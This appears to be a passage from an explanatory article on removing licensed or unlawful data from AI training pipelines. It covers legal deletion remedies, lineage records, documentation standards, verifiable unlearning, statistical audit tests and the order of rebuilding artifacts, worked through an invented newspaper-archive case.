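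The FTC's wording covers artifacts that depend on the data, while the European test covers artifacts that still contain personal data, so the two can lead to opposite results. A learning rate tuned on medical records depends on them but reveals nothing about any patient, so European law would give little reason to delete it. It would give more reason to delete a tokenizer that contains " davidjl", because that entry is part of a real person's username. Reward models are harder to judge, because they can retain traces of private text that the models trained with them never reproduce.

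### Does later deletion cure unlawful copying?

*Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that a developer who copies protected works without permission breaks copyright law when the copy is made, so deleting the data later can reduce the damages but can't erase the violation. The argument holds even if unlearning works perfectly and the model's outputs match those of a retrained model. Licenses and website terms may create further liability that doesn't depend on copyright.

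The paper assumes that unauthorized training infringes copyright, though it cites several legal scholars who regard training as fair use because a model extracts patterns rather than expression. Its second argument is that a model's weights are themselves a copy if someone can recover the works from them. That argument could apply to a file of saved teacher answers, which could contain long protected passages, but almost certainly not to a pruning mask or a list of short strings.

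### How much should a company have to delete?

Supporters of broad deletion want to take away what a company gained from the data. Then-Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote in his statement on Everalbum that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*). Winters (2024) writes in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that a business should not keep profiting from models built or improved with illegally obtained data. If a company only has to delete the files, it can collect data unlawfully, train on it, and then delete files it no longer needs.

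This argument is strongest when regulators can't impose fines. The FTC couldn't fine OkCupid for a first violation of this kind, and the settlement didn't order deletion, so the company only had to make a promise. A broad rule is also simple to apply, because a regulator doesn't have to measure how much the data contributed to each artifact.

Critics object that the remedy often has little to do with the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) discusses Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, which paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete all "affected work product" even though its use of models was not the real issue. The remedy also covers models built only "in part" from unlawful data. If one percent of a model's training data was unlawful, deleting the model also destroys what the developer lawfully built from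 the other 99 percent, and users lose a product that may never have harmed anyone.

Some deletion orders already contain exceptions that could limit how much is lost. Winters quotes the FTC's settlement with X-Mode, which required the location data broker to delete its past location data and all products made from it unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. A similar exception for artifacts would let a developer keep a learning rate but not saved teacher outputs.

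Only the developer has the old data and the records of how it built each artifact, so a regulator that has to prove that the deleted data influenced an artifact will usually fail. A developer that wants to keep an artifact can much more easily rebuild it without the data and show that the difference doesn't matter. If rebuilding would mean repeating pretraining, as it could for a reward model, the developer might prefer to delete the artifact.

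## How can an audit trace, test and repair these artifacts?

An auditor has to trace which artifacts could depend on the removed data, test whether they do, and choose a repair for each. An invented case shows how these steps fit together.

A newspaper licensed an archive of 200,000 articles to a developer. The license has ended, and the developer must remove the archive. The developer had used the articles to build a tokenizer, give a quality classifier examples of good text, and train a teacher model. It had also trained a reward model on preference pairs that compare summaries of the articles. It now sells a student model whose own training files contain none of the articles.

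### Tracing every path from the archive

A *lineage record* lists the data and earlier artifacts that a developer used to compute an artifact. Together, these records form a graph with an arrow from each input to everything built from it. The auditor marks the archive, then keeps marking items that have a marked input until none are left unmarked.

| Item | Built from | Paths from the archive |
|---|---|---|
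| Tokenizer | Archive, sample of web text | 1 |
| Quality classifier | Archive, random web pages | 1 |
| Selected web text | Web collection, quality classifier | 1 |
| Teacher | Archive, selected web text, tokenizer | 3 |
| Saved answers | Teacher, public prompts | 3 |
| Reward model | Teacher as its base model, preference pairs about the archive | 4 |
| Student | Saved answers, selected web text, tokenizer, reward model | 9 |

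Each item's number is the total number of paths to its inputs, with the archive or the pairs about it counting as one. Nine paths lead from the archive to the student, even though a search of the student's training files would find no articles.

A path from the archive to an artifact shows only that the artifact could depend on the archive. The tokenizer, for instance, might have been the same without it. A missing arrow is more dangerous. If nobody recorded which classifier selected the web text, that text would appear independent of the archive, and the developer would use it again to train the next teacher.

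A useful record needs at least these entries:

- the exact version of each dataset
- the exact version of each parent artifact, since "the teacher" may mean a different model next year
- the code and settings
- the random seed, so that someone can repeat the run
- the start and end times, which show whether the run came before or after a removal
- any outside model that supplied text, labels or scores, with its version and the dates of use

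Developers can record a file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they change, then delete the file and still check later whether another copy is identical. But anyone who has an article can compute its hash and look for it in a list of hashes, so the list still reveals which articles the developer had. Lu and colleagues' definition of unlearning covers everything a system stores, which would include such a list. Taken literally, the definition could require the developer to destroy its evidence of the removal. A single hash for the whole archive reveals less, and adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from checking individual articles.

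### What existing documentation covers

SPDX and CycloneDX are open standards for listing a piece of software's components, which helps companies find known security flaws. Both can also hold lineage records. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that such standards were made for traditional software and need extensions to describe datasets, trained models and data pipelines properly.

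SPDX 3.0 has no link type specifically for tokenizers, filters, teachers or reward models, but its general types can describe them. A developer can record the run that built the tokenizer as a "build", then connect it to the archive with *hasInput* and to the tokenizer with *hasOutput*. The link *trainedOn* can connect the reward model to its preference pairs. SPDX also has fields for a build's parameters, configuration, and start and end times.

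SPDX has another link type, *hasDataFile*, which explicitly does not imply dependency. If the developer uses it to attach the tokenizer to the student, a program that follows dependencies will miss the tokenizer.

Most of this detail is optional. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require two links for each model, both about its license, so a developer can conform without naming any training data. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field can include data sources and preprocessing steps, but it holds free text, which software can't reliably follow from one artifact to the next.

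SPDX (2026) has released a test version of its next standard, 3.1, which may still change. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the number of link types has grown from 59 to 76. Bennet also describes a tool that collects information about models from sources such as GitHub and flags contradictions, for example between two stated licenses. The tool could save a lot of work, but it can't find a parent artifact that nobody mentioned.

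The example record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* is for a text-to-speech model. It names the training dataset and the parent model, and links to a separate account of how the parent was made. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to MBOM* calls such an account a *formulation* and allows one for anything, including data and algorithms, so a filter or reward model could have one too. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* also reserves property names for tokenizers.

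Disclosure laws ask for less detail because they inform the public and also protect trade secrets. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and it treats the four artifacts very differently:

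- *Teacher*: a provider must name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it trained on. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it gives a general description of their training data, if known and where people need it to exercise their rights.
- *Reward model*: AI feedback counts as synthetic data, and human feedback belongs under other sources, but there is no field for the reward model itself.
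- *Quality classifier*: the template excludes models that clean or enrich data. Its section on removing illegal content also excludes selection meant to make a model more capable.
- *Tokenizer*: the only mention is an optional comment on how the provider measured the size of its data.

The newspaper would learn little from these summaries. The student's summary would have to mention the teacher, but the teacher's summary wouldn't have to name the newspaper, because for commercially licensed data the template requires developers to state only whether licenses exist and what kinds of content they cover. A developer that had scraped the articles instead would have to list the newspaper's website only if it was in the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content.

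According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) offers a framework for judging the published summaries. Even a perfect summary would not include the versions and parent artifacts that an auditor needs.

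California's AB 2013 required developers to post documentation of their training data by January 1, 2026. The amended text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, covers datasets "used in the development" of a system. That could include the text used to train a tokenizer or classifier, although the law names neither.

| Scheme | Tokenizer | Quality classifier | Teacher | Reward model |
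|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | General links | General links | General links | General links |
| CycloneDX | Reserved property names | Formulation | Parent-model field or formulation | Formulation |
| EU template | Optional comment | Excluded | Name, if on the market | Feedback data only |
| California | Not named | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified data | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Not named |

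An auditor therefore has to rely mainly on the developer's internal records.

### What cryptographic proofs can add

Internal records can be wrong, and a dishonest developer can leave things out. A *proof of training data* would let an outsider check them. In one form, it works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of its complete list of data, code, settings and seeds. It can't change the list afterwards without changing the hash.
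2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes.
3. An auditor picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved point to the next, and checks that the weights match, apart from small rounding differences.

If the developer has falsified 5 of 100 intervals, an auditor who repeats 20 of them has a 68% chance of including at least one false one. The auditor needs access to the data to repeat them. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the developer show that it ran the computation correctly without revealing the data, but producing one takes far more computing power than the training itself.

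*Verifiable unlearning* applies the same idea to data removal. The developer proves that the removed record isn't on the current list and that the new weights come from running the agreed program on that list. The first proof is easy if the list is sorted by hash. For an article whose hash starts with 7A, the developer shows that two entries starting with 79 and 7C are next to each other, so the article can't be on the list.

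In the newspaper's case, the developer could prove that no archive article is on the student's list and that the student came from the listed inputs. But those inputs include the old tokenizer, selected web text, saved answers and reward model, so all nine paths remain. To rule out the archive's influence, the developer would need a similar proof for every parent artifact, back to the raw data.

Even a complete chain of proofs has gaps. A web page that copies an article but changes one word has a different hash, so the proof doesn't rule out the copy. The proof also doesn't cover choices made outside the listed program. If the developer tried 20 training recipes, compared them on the archive and published a hash only for the winner, the archive would not appear on the list.

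Different data can also produce the same weights. If a model estimates an average, a batch containing 2 and 8 changes it as much as a batch containing 4 and 6. A successful repeat run therefore shows that the listed data could have produced the weights, but not that the developer used that data. Publishing the hash before training makes it much harder to list data that wasn't used, because the developer has to plan the substitution in advance.

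### Rebuilding and comparing

Tracing leaves seven items that the archive may have influenced. The most direct test is to rebuild an artifact without the archive and compare it with the original. The test also requires new copies built with the archive, so the developer should run it before deleting the archive. Otherwise, the newspaper would have to lend its articles again.

One comparison is enough for the tokenizer because byte-pair encoding is deterministic. If the rest of the text stays fixed, any change in the vocabulary comes from the archive.

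Training a reward model does involve chance, so the developer needs several copies with different seeds. Suppose it measures how much higher each copy scores answers in the newspaper's style than plain answers to the same prompts, and gets these invented results:

| Reward models | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Five built with the archive | 0.42, 0.44, 0.47, 0.51, 0.55 |
| Five built without it | 0.29, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40 |

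All five copies built with the archive have larger differences than the other five. There are 252 ways to divide ten values into two groups of five. If the archive had no effect, each would be equally likely, so the chance of this split would be 1/252, or 0.4%. With only one copy of each kind, the developer might have compared 0.42 with 0.40 and concluded that the archive had no effect.

The outcome also depends on what else the developer rebuilds. If all ten reward models start from the old teacher, the test measures only the effect of the preference pairs. To measure the archive's full effect, the developer needs to start the five clean copies from a base model that was never trained on it.

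Removing the archive also shrinks the dataset, which can change an artifact regardless of what the articles contain. To separate the two effects, the developer can build a third group of copies from data that includes the archive but omits an equally large random sample of other text.

### Shadow copies and planted markers

Pretraining ten full-sized teachers would cost too much. The developer can train smaller shadow teachers with and without the archive, but a large model may memorize articles that a small one doesn't.

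Shadow copies are more practical for the quality classifier. In their attack on data selection, Wahdany and colleagues ran one test that used only the public image whose score changed most when a given private image was in the reference set. An auditor could likewise look for the web pages whose scores change most when the archive is among the classifier's examples. The auditor should choose these pages with one group of shadow classifiers and estimate the false-positive rate with another, because some pages will show a large difference in the first group by chance.

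If the newspaper had planned ahead, it could have tested the teacher without any shadow copies. For each of 20 articles, it would write 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, differing only in a made-up code. It would pick one version at random to insert in the article and keep the other 999 secret. Later, an auditor would rank all 1,000 versions by the probability the teacher assigns to each.

If the teacher never learned from the inserted sentence, that sentence is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. The chance that this happens for at least three of the 20 articles is 0.1%. Because the inserted sentence is chosen at random, the test's false-positive rate is exact for any teacher.

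These markers mainly detect memorized text. A student or reward model could depend on the archive without favoring any of the inserted sentences. The developer's filters might also have removed such odd sentences before training. Testing a filter requires markers that change what it selects, such as the images with false captions that Wahdany and colleagues planted.

### Testing several artifacts at once

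An auditor who tests four clean artifacts, each at a false-positive rate of 5%, has a good chance of accusing at least one of them wrongly. If the tests are independent, that chance is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Testing each artifact at 5%/4 = 1.25% keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

Suppose the auditor chooses one score for each artifact, such as the rare-entry score of Jain and colleagues for the tokenizer. The auditor then computes it for the real artifact and for n shadow copies built without the archive. If k of those copies score at least as high as the real artifact, the p-value is

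p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If the real artifact is clean and came from the same process as the shadow copies, p will be 1.25% or lower at most 1.25% of the time. These results are invented:

| Artifact | Clean shadow copies | Copies scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 199 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Quality classifier | 199 | 1 | 1% |
| Reward model | 199 | 7 | 4% |
| Teacher | 19 | 0 | 5% |

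The auditor flags the tokenizer and the classifier. The reward model's result would have been enough to flag it if that had been the only test, but it is weak evidence when there are four. The teacher scored higher than every clean copy, but this test could never have flagged it, because p can't fall below 5% with only 19 copies. The auditor would need at least 79.

Running many tests on a single artifact also produces false positives. A scan of 50,257 vocabulary entries at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 500 by chance. Madl's distill-lint tool scans a distilled student for tokens with unusually high probability. It uses clean "placebo" students to set its thresholds and corrects for the number of tokens tested.

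### Why a negative result proves little

The rare-entry test on tokenizers found 36.8% of member websites at a false-positive rate of 1%, and that was with the largest vocabulary. Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that a tokenizer did or didn't use a site. After a negative result, the probability that it did is

0.632 / (0.632 + 0.99) = 39%

A positive result would raise it to 97%. The test can therefore support an accusation, but it can hardly clear anyone.

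Madl argues that a test is fit for field use only if it has a fixed threshold and a known false-negative rate, even when the trait is unknown and the model may be different. He found no such test that works before training for any of the naturally occurring traits he studied. His distill-lint also can't rule out habits such as sycophancy. For those, he recommends controlling where the training data and teacher come from, which requires lineage records.

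A developer that wants to keep an artifact needs to show instead that its effect is small. Suppose the developer had also used the archive to tune the teacher's learning rate. It retrains a smaller model several times with the old and the retuned rate, and estimates that the old one changes accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. If the auditor had agreed beforehand to ignore effects under 0.5 points, this would be a good reason to keep the setting. The developer couldn't make the same argument for the saved answers, because they can carry far more information and no single measure covers all of it.

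### Choosing articles for comparison

An auditor might test whether the teacher trained on the archive by comparing its error on archive articles with its error on other news articles. But if the archive ends in 2020 and the other articles are from 2026, even a teacher that never trained on the archive may have lower error on it, because its training data covers older events better.

This mistake has affected published research. Jain and colleagues cite work showing that such differences explain some reported successes of membership inference attacks on language models. They also cite a study in which many of these attacks did little better than chance on models trained on the Pile.

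The newspaper could have avoided the problem by holding back a random 10% of its articles when it licensed the archive. These would match the others in age, topic and style. The newspaper would also have to keep them off the web, where the developer's crawler could find them. Articles that the developer missed are a poorer substitute, since it may have missed them because of a paywall or unusual formatting, for example.

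Auditors can check for such differences by training a classifier to separate the two groups using only their text, as Tong and colleagues did with websites.

### Choosing a repair

The main repairs differ in both cost and guarantee.

| Repair | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild without the archive | Minutes for a tokenizer, a full pretraining run for a teacher | No influence from the archive, if every parent artifact is clean |
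| Remove a separately trained part | Planning ahead and usually some accuracy | The same, if the parts share no artifact built from the archive |
| Approximate unlearning | Much less than retraining | Usually none for deep networks |
| Replace with an artifact of known origin | Adapting other models to it | Depends on the other developer's records |
| Differential privacy from the start | Lower quality, because training adds noise | A limit on each record's influence, but a weak one for a whole archive |
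| Retire the artifact | Losing what it did | No further use, but models already built with it keep its influence |

Rebuilding gives the clearest guarantee, but rebuilding the teacher is very expensive. Bogen and colleagues mention that a developer could collect removal requests and handle many in one retraining run, though each request would then have to wait.

Rebuilding an artifact can also disrupt whatever relies on it. Achille and colleagues warn that retraining a model, even on the same data, can change its behavior enough to cause problems in later steps. For example, a developer who keeps every page that scores above 0.8 might keep 5% of pages with the old classifier and 8% with the new one, and would then have to choose a new cutoff.

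Dividing the training data among separate models makes later removals faster. Achille and colleagues cite results on seven image-classification tasks in which the fastest such methods removed an example in as little as 0.3% of the time needed for retraining, though with more errors. If the whole archive had gone into one part, the developer could now drop that part with almost no computation. But a model trained on a single kind of source tends to fit it too closely, and Achille and colleagues expect a combination of such models to perform badly.

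Separate models also don't help if they all use a tokenizer or filter built from the full dataset. The developer could avoid this by building both from what Achille and colleagues call a "safe core", data the developer knows it will never have to remove. This seems practical because tokenizers and filters need much less data than a teacher model.

Replacing an artifact works only if the new one's history is better known than the old one's. A public tokenizer may be just as likely to have been trained on text from the newspaper's website, and switching to it would mean training new embeddings. If the tokenizer's builder has published its full training text, the auditor can search that text for the archive.

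Achille and colleagues describe differential privacy as protecting against the removal of a small part of the data, such as all the works of one artist. That holds only if the guarantee covers the artist's works as a group, because a guarantee for single records weakens as the group grows. To protect the whole newspaper, the developer would have had to treat its entire archive as one record and add far more noise.

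### Why the order of repairs matters

An artifact is clean only if its own data and all its parents are clean. The developer therefore has to repair parents before anything built from them:

1. Remove the archive, any copies of its articles in the web collection, and the preference pairs about them.
2. Rebuild the tokenizer and the quality classifier.
3. Select the web text again.
4. Train a new teacher from random weights.
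5. Generate new answers with it.
6. Train a new reward model, with the new teacher as its base model.
7. Train a new student.

Making repairs in the wrong order can be expensive. If the developer retrains the teacher and then discovers that the archive helped to build the tokenizer, it has to pay for pretraining twice.

Six of the nine paths would remain if the developer made all the easier repairs but kept the old teacher. In this case, the developer rebuilds the tokenizer and classifier, selects the web text again and drops the affected preference pairs. It then trains a new reward model from the old teacher and a new student on the old saved answers. Three of the remaining paths run through the saved answers and three through the reward model. Training a new teacher and building the reward model from it would remove the three paths through the reward model, but the other three would remain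 as long as the developer reused the old answers.

A clean model can also become dependent on the archive again. The developer might train a new student only on the remaining data, find it slightly worse than the old one, and then distill the old teacher into it. Everything later built from that student would also depend on the archive.

Achille and colleagues propose a more careful version of this, in which a model trained on the original data generates synthetic data that stay as far from the originals as possible. A new model is trained on the synthetic data, which act as a "clean room" between it and the originals. This may reduce copying, but the new model still depends on the originals, so it doesn't meet the standard of rebuilding without them. In their example, a flower classifier trained on the synthetic images reached 52% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the real images.

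If a new teacher costs too much, the developer could use another company's model, but it should first find out whether that model was also trained on the archive. An EU summary might not show this, since it lists only the largest scraped websites. The European Commission encourages providers to answer rights holders who ask about other sites, so the newspaper could ask the other company, though the company doesn't have to reply.

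After the repairs, the auditor traces the graph again from the archive to the new student and should find no paths. The developer also needs to delete the old versions and set its training software to reject any file whose hash matches one of them. Otherwise, an engineer could restore the old answers from a backup and use them to train another model.
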